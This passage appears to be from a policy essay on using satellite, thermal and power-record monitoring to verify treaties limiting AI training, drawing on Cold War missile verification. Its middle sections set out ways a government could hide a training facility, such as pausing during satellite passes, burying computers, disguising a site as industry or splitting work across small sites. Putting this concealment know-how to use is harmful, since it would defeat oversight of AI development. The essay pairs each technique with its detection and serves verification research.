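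From above, the main building looks much like a warehouse, a large box with a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation as the signs that together distinguish a data center. The Abilene site is cooled by rows of chillers, which are long boxes with 24 fans each. Google's data center in Omaha uses cooling towers with fans 5.5 meters across, which are easy to count in a sharp commercial image. Backup generators are plain boxes without fans, set in neat rows. In the United States a substation is usually a gray slab covered with transformers and cables, but builders in China often put a roof over the substation.

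The equipment can also give a rough idea of the power supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares two substations of similar size in its study of the first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had said that one could supply 150 MW, which suggested that the other could supply about the same. The utility later announced that the second would supply another 150 MW.

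Some sites also burn gas to make their own electricity. Gas turbines are larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. At Colossus, the owner had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs in spring 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the owner began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from that October showed 12. Turbines may also be some distance from the site they power. SpaceXAI put some of Colossus 2's turbines across the state line in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*.

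A monitor can see the most during construction. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's database take from just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, and the pictures are free. They would therefore photograph a site about 73 times in a year of construction, and about 29 of those pictures would be clear even if cloud hid the site 60 percent of the time.

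Janosov, in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*, used Sentinel-2 images to look for when builders cleared the vegetation. The start of construction was detectable at 19 sites, and 14 had lost substantial vegetation. The method works less well on land that was already bare.

Satellite pictures of a data center at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, show how well a monitor can follow construction. In April 2025 the developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. A picture taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and later ones show the steel frame only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The Federation of American Scientists, whose analyst already knew where to look, also found two fenced construction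 yards in a picture from May 2024, five months before the company announced the project.

### Where the heat goes

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Khazna, a data center company, planned a 100 MW facility on 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 watts per square meter. At that density, a 1 GW site would cover one square kilometer.

By comparison, ground that radiates well emits about

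σT⁴

watts per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Ground at 15 degrees Celsius, or 288 kelvins, emits about 390 watts per square meter. The data center therefore releases more than two and a half times as much heat as the same area of ground radiates. If all of it left as extra radiation, the whole square kilometer would have to be at about 120 degrees Celsius, and any thermal satellite would pick it out easily.

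In practice most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor. Fans have to move about 80,000 cubic meters of air a second to carry off 1 GW if the air warms by 10°C. Thermal cameras use wavelengths that clear air hardly absorbs, so they mostly record the surfaces below the warm air rather than the air itself. Cooling towers remove heat mainly by evaporating water. Removing the whole gigawatt this way would evaporate about 400 kilograms of water a second, and the vapor might be only slightly warmer than the surrounding air when it left.

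The camera can still record the warm tops of the cooling units. If these cover a tenth of the site, or 100,000 square meters, and are 20 degrees warmer than the ground around them, each square meter radiates about 120 watts more than the ground does. The total is 12 MW, so only about 1 percent of the site's heat is available for the satellite to measure.

Gas turbines add to the heat. A turbine that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity releases 1.5 gigawatts of heat for every gigawatt of electricity it generates. Its exhaust stacks are also far hotter than a chiller.

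Heat released into water can be easier to trace because the water's surface radiates. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a study that used satellites to follow warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers. That plant had a capacity of about 5,900 MW and released its water at one point on the surface, so a data center on a river would leave a much fainter trail.

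During the day, the sun can deliver about as much heat to a data center's roof as the computers inside produce, so an ordinary warehouse may look just as warm. Thermal images taken at night avoid most of this problem, although pavement and ponds stay warm after sunset.

### A warm exhaust in a large pixel

A warm cooling exhaust fades in a coarse thermal picture just as a warm truck does. If the exhaust measures 10 by 10 meters and is 20 degrees warmer than its surroundings, it fills 1 percent of a pixel (picture element) 100 meters on a side and raises the reading by roughly

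0.01 × 20 = 0.2 degrees.

At 3.5 meters per pixel, the same exhaust covers about eight pixels, and those entirely within it show nearly the full 20 degrees.

Each thermal pixel from the American Landsat satellites covers a square of ground 100 meters wide. The satellites' cameras can register a difference of 0.2 degrees between neighboring pixels, but fields, roofs and roads commonly differ by several degrees. *HeatMat* (2026), a study of city temperatures, puts Landsat's accuracy, meaning how close a reading comes to the true temperature, at about 3 degrees.

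A large site is easier to detect than a single exhaust. If the cooling units cover a tenth of a square kilometer, as in the earlier example, they raise the average temperature of about a hundred Landsat pixels by 2 degrees. An analyst who knew the site might notice that at night, but could not tell which equipment was warm. Landsat's temperature maps can look sharper than they are because, as *HeatCast* (2026) explains, the US Geological Survey distributes the 100-meter measurements on a 30-meter grid, which adds pixels without adding detail.

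| Thermal sensor | Pixel width | Smallest difference it registers | Chances to image a site, before cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIIRS, on American weather satellites | 750 m | under 0.1 degrees | at least twice a day |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | about 0.1 degrees or less | every 8 days with both |
| HotSat-2, commercial | 3.5 m | probably larger | about once a day |

HotSat-2 belongs to the British company SatVu and has been in orbit since 30 March 2026. Small pixels collect less radiation, so a camera this sharp is usually less sensitive. UP42's *SatVu*, a sales listing, offers daily pictures anywhere in the world. That is plausible for one satellite that works by day and night. If it can reach a strip 1,000 kilometers wide, it has about 1.3 chances a day to photograph a site at Moscow's latitude. But cloud blocks many of these chances, and customers compete for the camera's time.

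HotSat-2 is also limited in how accurately it can measure temperature. Teague and colleagues explain that its camera uses wavelengths of about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, while satellites that measure the true temperature of the sea compare two channels near 11 and 12 micrometers to correct for moisture in the air. The shorter wavelengths also include some reflected sunlight during the day. This is a modest handicap for a treaty monitor, who usually needs only a relative reading to tell whether one chiller is warmer than the next.

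The monitor would depend on very few satellites. The camera on HotSat-1, the first of the series, failed after launch. The European Space Agency (ESA) describes a planned constellation of nine satellites, which would raise the chances to about twelve a day by the same calculation. Governments may have sharper thermal cameras that they do not discuss.

### Attempts to find data centers

The best published result for a search comes from Joshua Clymer's 2025 classifier, which judges from a satellite picture whether a building is a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. A 10 MW site can run about 10,000 H100s.

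The difference makes sense physically. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that a 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a row of large towers beside a small building is unusual. At 1 MW, the operator can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

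Four misses are too few to show where detection fails, and none of the sites in the test needed to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a wide search. Suppose the world has 1,000 data centers above 10 MW, within the range of 335 to 1,325 they cite. If software checked a million buildings, found all 1,000 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, analysts would face about 10,000 false alarms.

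Epoch AI usually has a lead before it searches satellite images. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked there for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings to an Amazon data center in Indiana. NPIC's analysts recognized missile sites by their layouts in the same way. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The figure had been 15 percent a year earlier. Most of the leads came from company announcements, news stories, permits and other databases, so the increase does not show how many sites could be found from satellite images alone.

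The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably identify even very large data centers without prior leads, because the buildings may look too generic. Clymer's result suggests this is somewhat too pessimistic. Still, recognizing a data center in a picture of one is easier than finding it among all the factories in a country.

### Attempts to measure power and activity

Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power from the cooling equipment. Epoch AI uses the formula

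computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. It estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At the Omaha site, seven towers with two fans each gave 210.5 MW. A permit for the same towers listed a water flow that works out to about 212 MW.

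When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates fell between 77 and 118 percent of that figure. It expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These results are encouraging but probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing some of the reference figures. A fair test would require sites that were not used to build the model.

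An analyst who mistakes the type of equipment can be much further off. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The method does not yet work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Floor area is a cruder guide to power because power density varies so much. Khazna's plan for Ajman works out at 1 kilowatt per square meter, while Koopmanschap and Barten's compact 10 MW facility works out at 5. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024) studied 2,132 American data centers, measuring buildings from map data, and had to estimate the power capacity of 337 of them.

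These methods estimate how much power a site could use, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. To find out what a site is actually doing, an analyst needs to observe its heat or some other sign of activity.

The largest thermal study so far, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), had serious problems with its pixels. It reported that land surfaces warmed by an average of 2 degrees after AI data centers began operating. Fortune (2026) reports a sample of more than 6,000 data centers between 2004 and 2024, with increases of up to 9 degrees in some places. If computers caused this warming, even coarse public sensors could detect when a data center switched on.

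Masley, a blogger who checked the physics, argues that the satellites were mostly recording new roofs and parking lots, which can be 20 to 35 degrees warmer than grass on a sunny day. The study used data with pixels at least 500 meters wide, and paving a tenth of such a pixel would raise its average by 2 degrees or more even with no computers running. Masley also calculated that all the heat from a 100 MW site, spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometers, comes to 12.5 watts per square meter. That is not quite enough to produce the 1.5 degrees of warming the study reported. Only 2 to 5 percent of the heat would plausibly reach the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 degrees.

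This criticism is convincing on the size of the effect, but it doesn't explain why temperatures jumped when the data centers opened, since construction should have warmed the sites gradually. Masley suspects that the opening dates were unreliable but admits that the jump is still a mystery. Comparing the data centers with new warehouses of the same size would help, but Masley found no such control in the study.

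Sharper thermal pictures avoid much of this confusion. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that a HotSat-1 picture released by SatVu shows heat at the cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards of a bitcoin-mining site at Rockdale, Texas. HotSat-2 has since photographed the data center at Abilene. According to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), it also photographed a Cuban refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the plant's first products from domestic crude oil. These examples come from SatVu, which sells such pictures, and a few good images are not enough to establish an error rate.

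SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* infers from drone thermal images that a finished 50 MW building at a data center in Vineland was not operating in March 2026, although its reported start date was October 2025. SynMax sells such monitoring, and a drone flies much closer than a satellite. But the case shows why a monitor would want thermal images as well as ordinary ones, since the cooling equipment was already on the roof and the building could have looked operational without them.

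Radar has had the least attention. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar and thermal studies of data centers as future work.

### What the pictures cannot settle

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. Bitcoin mines are an obvious source of confusion because they also run day and night and need a lot of cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, roughly half that of all the sites in Epoch AI's database.

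Even at a known AI site, satellites cannot photograph the chips through the roof, so Epoch AI usually infers their type from what the owner has been buying. The type matters because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. New Carlisle draws the most power of the sites in the table but ranks third in computing capacity. An analyst who assumed that its chips were as efficient as Abilene's would estimate its capacity at about 1.28 million H100 equivalents instead of 818,000, which is more than 50% too high. Under a treaty that limited computing capacity, this error could make a legal site appear to be in violation.

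Pictures also do not show who is using the chips. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from the owners of data centers, and the terms for a particular site are often secret.

The hardest distinction is between training a model and serving one to users, since the same chips can do both. Training tends to keep the chips busy around the clock, while demand from users rises and falls during the day. In principle, thermal images taken at different hours could reveal this difference. Scher and Thiergart suggest that steady temperatures could at least show that a data center is in use. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other work, and the weather changes how hard the cooling units run.

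A limit on the size of a training run would therefore be much harder to check than a limit on the size of a facility. Some of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban any run of more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and others would set the limit at 10²⁷. An H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 100,000 of them would pass the lower limit in about 35 hours and the higher one in about five months. A satellite would have time to photograph the building in either case, but the pictures would look the same if the chips were answering users' questions instead.

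## Which Soviet techniques would hide an AI training facility

A government could break a limit on AI training by misusing a data center that monitors know about or by building a secret one. Soviet crews concealed work at known silos and hid launchers parked in forests. An AI facility's size matters at least as much as the technique used to hide it, because satellites have little to photograph at a small facility.

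### Pausing when a satellite passes

An operator who stopped the chips during every satellite pass would hide the activity, but the building, substation and cooling equipment would still appear in every ordinary picture.

The pauses would also lengthen the training run. SatVu's nine planned thermal satellites would have about 12 chances a day to image a site. If the operator stopped the chips for eight minutes each time, it would lose 96 minutes of training a day, or 7 percent. With 40 such satellites, it would lose more than seven hours a day. Saving and restarting the work would take extra time, and the cooling equipment would stay warm for a while after the chips stopped.

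A determined government might accept a 7 percent loss. Training clusters already stop often: Teague and colleagues cite Meta's 54-day training run for Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions on 16,384 chips, or about eight a day. But if a gigawatt of demand disappeared and came back a dozen times a day, it would look to a grid operator like a large power station failing repeatedly, and the times would match the satellite timetable.

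Electricity records could also reveal training at a known site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests this against operators who try to disguise their training. It divides the power record into five-minute windows and sets the alarm so that only 1 percent of windows from a site without training trigger it. Such a site would produce about 20 false alarms a week. A disguised run that triggered the alarm three times as often would produce about 60, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if the windows are roughly independent.

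The method has limits. Under one version of the test, the evidence against 25 of the runs did not build up on average, so the test would not have flagged them however long the monitor watched. Other kinds of computing can also resemble training. The method also needs a continuous power record, which has to come from a meter or a utility because satellites pass overhead too rarely to supply one.

### Roofs and nets

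A data center already has a roof, so an extra cover would hide mainly the chillers, generators and transformers outside. Epoch AI could then no longer count the fans on the chillers, which it already can't do at Amazon's standard buildings. American analysts lost a measurement in much the same way when the Soviets put a shelter over a missile silo.

A cover must let air through, though. A 1-gigawatt site needs 80,000 cubic meters of cooling air each second. At an air speed of 5 meters a second, that requires 16,000 square meters of openings for intake and about as much for exhaust, each an area larger than two football fields. A 10-megawatt site would need only 160 square meters for each, which would not look odd on a factory. Covering the equipment would therefore work much better at a small site than at a large one.

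The monitor would have other evidence of a large site. Pictures from the construction period would show the equipment arriving, unless the cover went up first. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI combines its pictures of cooling equipment with land-use maps and gas turbine permits, although a secretive government would not publish such records. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, aircraft and drones can photograph details a few centimeters across and see under the edge of a roof from the side. But they need access to the airspace, which the government can refuse.

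### Decoys

A decoy data center wastes the monitor's time but does not hide a real one. If the treaty limits total computing capacity, a convincing decoy also counts toward its owner's limit, as a dummy launcher would have.

A decoy needs warm cooling equipment to pass a thermal check. That might not take much power, since a thermal satellite receives radiation equal to only about 1 percent of a real site's heat. A decoy could therefore fool inspectors who relied on thermal pictures alone, but electricity records or one visit would show that it was fake.

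Anyone hiding a training facility has little reason to build decoys, because the many ordinary data centers around the world can serve the same purpose. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 100 kilowatts, and infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 are above 1 megawatt. That range is too wide for a monitor to know how many sites would need checking.

A more serious risk is that an owner could openly declare a data center but lie about what its chips were doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. The claim would be suspicious because the company has no obvious reason to run them, not because of anything a satellite recorded. Several proposals would have inspectors rerun parts of the declared work to check the declared results.

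### Burying the computers

Rock would hide the building and its cooling equipment but not remove the heat. If water carries the heat away, the necessary flow is

flow = P / (C × ΔT)

where P is the heat in watts, ΔT is the number of degrees by which the water warms, and C is the heat that warms a cubic meter of water by one degree, about 4.18 million joules. For 1 gigawatt and 10 degrees, this gives about 24 cubic meters a second, more than a third of the average flow of the Thames at London.

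The builders would also have to put the excavated rock somewhere. The table assumes 5 kilowatts of computing per square meter, ceilings 5 meters high and about 1 kilowatt per H100 chip, and it leaves out access tunnels.

| Facility | H100 equivalents | Water warmed by 10 degrees | Broken rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 1,000,000 | 24 m³ a second | 1,500,000 m³ |
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 2.4 m³ a second | 150,000 m³ |
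| 10 MW | 10,000 | 0.24 m³ a second | 15,000 m³ |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 0.024 m³ a second | 1,500 m³ |

Excavating the largest facility would produce about a fifth as much rock as the plausible estimate for Yamantau, whose construction American satellites recorded for years. A 10-megawatt facility would produce 1,500 truckloads, no more than an ordinary road tunnel or small mine might. Using an existing mine would require less digging, so a monitor would want a list of large mines and caverns before the treaty took effect.

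Warm water is easier to notice in a river or calm water than in most open coastal water. A river that carries 200 cubic meters a second would warm by about 1.2 degrees after mixing with the water from a 1-gigawatt site. An analyst could compare the river upstream and downstream in the same thermal image, then check whether a known power station or factory explained the difference. Teague and colleagues calculate that 150 megawatts released into calm water would warm the surface by about 0.7 degrees, or 2.4 degrees in summer, when warm water stays near the top. In most open coastal water, the current would dilute the heat until the warming was smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees.

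Monitors have tools besides satellites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how small a facility such sensors could find. Even if the digging is obvious, its purpose may not be, as at Yamantau. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Webster speculates that a large military complex near Beijing might conceal a campus for building advanced AI. He acknowledges that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert program would hide such evidence. By that reasoning, outsiders cannot disprove the suspicion, much as cloud and trees kept them from disproving suspicions about the missing missiles at Plesetsk.

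### Sinking them in the sea

Researchers disagree about how easily a data center on the seabed could be hidden. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, monitors would probably have trouble finding one. Teague and colleagues agree that satellites would probably miss one in operation, but they think its construction would be hard to conceal.

A training run on 100,000 H100 equivalents would need 150 to 200 megawatts, or 75 to 100 underwater steel capsules of 2 megawatts each. Outsiders have not verified the operation of any capsule that large. Perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could make the capsules, and a similar number of ships could lay the power cable. Monitors could watch the shipyards and ships by satellite, and compare the ships' positions in radar images with the positions they broadcast.

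Maintenance is an even bigger obstacle. Technicians in an ordinary data center replace failed parts and clean optical connections by hand, but a sealed capsule has to come to the surface for this work. An operator could install many spares, but repair ships would probably still have to return repeatedly. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would more likely hide a facility underground or disguise it as industry, which seems right.

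### Disguise as ordinary industry

Amrom Katz's imaginary missile factory is closer to how an AI training facility might be hidden today than any technique the Soviets actually used. Teague and colleagues consider an ordinary industrial building the easiest disguise, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention and the construction would look routine.

Any disguise for an AI training facility has to account for its electricity use. Suppose a 1-gigawatt site posed as an aluminum smelter, one of the few industrial plants that use that much power. Making a ton of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so the smelter should ship about 1,700 tons of metal a day and take in roughly twice that weight of refined ore. An analyst who saw no such traffic on the railroad would have good reason to ask for an on-site inspection. The same check counts against the idea that there is a secret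 factory inside Yamantau.

At 10 megawatts, many more industries are plausible as a cover. The cooling towers may still be too large for the building, a mismatch that made such sites recognizable in Joshua Clymer's test. But that test included no disguised sites, and a larger building would make the towers look normal. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment is similar to the central chillers that serve 19 percent of American commercial floor space. At 100 kilowatts, it resembles packaged air conditioners, which serve 58 percent.

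Utility records could help identify mid-sized facilities. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, while a training cluster draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Telephone exchanges, cold stores and many chemical plants also draw steady power, so this pattern is only a reason to look further. The monitor would also need cooperation from utilities in the suspected country.

### Many small sites

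A government could divide a million H100 equivalents among 100 sites of 10 megawatts or 1,000 sites of 1 megawatt. Each site would be harder to recognize, but the monitor would have more chances to find one. If each of 100 sites had an independent 3 percent chance of discovery, the monitor would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. As with Katz's factories, one discovery would prove a violation but not expose the rest, although investigators might be able to trace other sites through the first one's purchasing records.

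The sites would also have to exchange results. In ordinary training, the chips do this after every step, and long distances slow the exchange. A large model can take more than 500,000 steps, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, so one extra second per step would add nearly six days to the run. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges, but this can make training less effective.

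Companies that work openly can already train a model across distant sites. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data center. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on chips spread over three continents. That run took about 6 × 10²² operations. The strictest treaty proposal would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, about 17 times as many, so the run provides little evidence about runs large enough to break such a ban.

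Introl also describes a Chinese network that began operating on 3 December 2025 and connects data centers in 40 cities, up to 2,000 kilometers apart. Chinese media reported that it reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. This is weak evidence because Introl sells data center services and calls the figure remarkable "if validated". An efficiency figure for pooled computing also may not apply to one large training run split among all the cities.

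Google's example shows that a few large sites can share a training run. Hundreds of small secret sites would be much harder to coordinate, and each would need a fast connection, repair staff and its own supply of chips. Several proposals would limit how fast chips can communicate with the outside, partly to prevent training spread across sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that any given limit will become harder to enforce as methods for training over slow connections improve.

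### How likely monitors are to find a hidden facility

Koopmanschap and Barten give the clearest estimate of what size of facility monitors could detect. Without concealment, monitors could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100 equivalents. With concealment, they could not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000, although a facility of 100,000 would be difficult to hide. These estimates are judgments, and the lower figure rests on a single study by Clymer. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that they know little about how much a government could hide if it tried hard.

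That range overlaps with the proposed treaty limits. Two of the proposals they compare would prohibit computing faster than 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 5,000 or 50,000 H100 chips running at top speed. A facility could exceed the lower limit and still be too small for satellites to identify reliably.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, focuses on finding chips instead of buildings. Its Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control AI development. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes the group's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, mainly because most are in enormous data centers and the governments could trace the rest through sales records. Rodriguez and Cox say about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that governments could declare, but they are describing the same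 plan, so their figure is not independent confirmation.

The project estimates with 80 percent confidence, as quoted in a comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes that China starts a year before the agreement and cheats competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. Replies to the post put the median at 1.5 million H100 equivalents, before any later detection. That is more than Colossus 2 had in late 2026, but the scenario begins several years later, when the world has far more chips. The project's members disagreed among themselves and describe their uncertainty as substantial.

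Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to remain unaccounted for, which is about 5 percent of the total and more than three times the share in Plan A. Much of the difference probably arises because they rely on public information, while Plan A assumes that both governments can read the manufacturers' customer records. Some of the unaccounted-for chips may belong to universities or small companies that have hidden nothing.

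Whether 1.5 percent is dangerous depends on how long the project can stay hidden. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. If monitors had a 20 percent chance of finding it each year, its chance of staying hidden for ten years would be 11 percent. If they had a 5 percent chance each year, it would be 60 percent. The ten-year figure holds only if the project doesn't obtain much better algorithms, and Plan A's summary warns that chips and algorithms improve every year.

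The agreement also has to last that long. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's creators put the chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. After a collapse, a government could use its hidden chips openly. They would add little to the declared ones, so the collapse itself might matter more than the cheating.

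People may be a better source than satellites, as Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek were on Soviet biological weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. It proposes tracking researchers in related fields and protecting whistleblowers. It says a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret effort but might miss a few researchers using common hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats covert projects separately from the monitoring of declared companies and chips in its list of 28 ways to check a ban on research.

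### Which SALT rules could carry over

A ban on deliberate concealment would work best if it followed SALT II's rule on silo shelters. The parties could prohibit covering cooling and power equipment in ways that impede verification, whatever the motive. Companies enclose such equipment for ordinary reasons, such as noise, so they would want an exemption for current practices, and the old disputes about what counts as current would return. The ban would add little against a secret site, because failing to declare the site would already violate the treaty.

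A baseline of declared sites would help monitors more. Seven of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. If governments also tracked every new chip from the factory, monitors would have to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement. The INF Treaty's declarations revealed hundreds of stored missiles that satellites could not count, and a declaration of chips could likewise reveal computers inside buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors also compare each building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

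Ambiguous cases would need something like the Standing Consultative Commission, where a company could explain an unexpected heat source in private without publishing its customers' names. Privacy would be harder to keep than in the 1970s, because journalists and researchers can now buy satellite pictures and publish accusations first. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents of an agreement could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. Private meetings would not stop those opponents, but could settle some cases before they became political.

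SALT did not provide for access on request, although START's garage-roof rule is a precedent. Six of the eight sets of proposals include short-notice inspections of suspect sites. These would work well against a large facility, since nobody can remove a gigawatt of cooling equipment overnight, but someone could drive two servers with 16 chips away in a van before the inspectors arrived.

The literature also disagrees most about whether inspection is feasible. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks workable approaches exist for many agreements, and that research now could reduce both their cost and their security risks. He expects the worst political obstacles with mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons, not with data centers. War on the Rocks argues that closer inspection exposes more secrets, limits on inspection leave more doubt, and better software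 for detecting violations also lets inspectors infer things the treaty does not cover. Harack's case is stronger for finding and counting chips, which requires little knowledge of what they compute, than for checking the computations themselves.

### Where the comparison with missiles fails

The Soviet state owned its missile silos, built them on territory it controlled and operated them with its own troops. A data center's owner, host country and user may all be different. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data center projects outside the United States, and their initial estimate is that American companies operated 48 percent of them, measured by investment. This suggests that the US government could get information about many foreign sites through American companies, which it could never do with Soviet missiles.

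The same arrangement makes it easier to conceal a training run from monitors without hiding a building. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers to train their latest models, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 chips. According to the report, such rentals were neither secret nor illegal under American law at the time. A treaty would therefore need records of customers as well as sites.

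Innocent sites also outnumber suspicious ones far more than they did in the search for missile silos. American analysts counted about 1,400 Soviet silos, and almost nothing else looked like one. If a search for data centers left 1,000 doubtful buildings, inspectors working at the INF Treaty's highest rate of 20 short-notice inspections a year would need 50 years to check them all. They would need many more inspections a year, or better evidence about which buildings to inspect.

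Late discovery would also be worse than it was in the Soviet case. When American analysts found unfinished dismantling in 1976, Soviet crews could still complete it. A trained model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive, so inspectors who find the data center after the training run has ended may not recover every copy.
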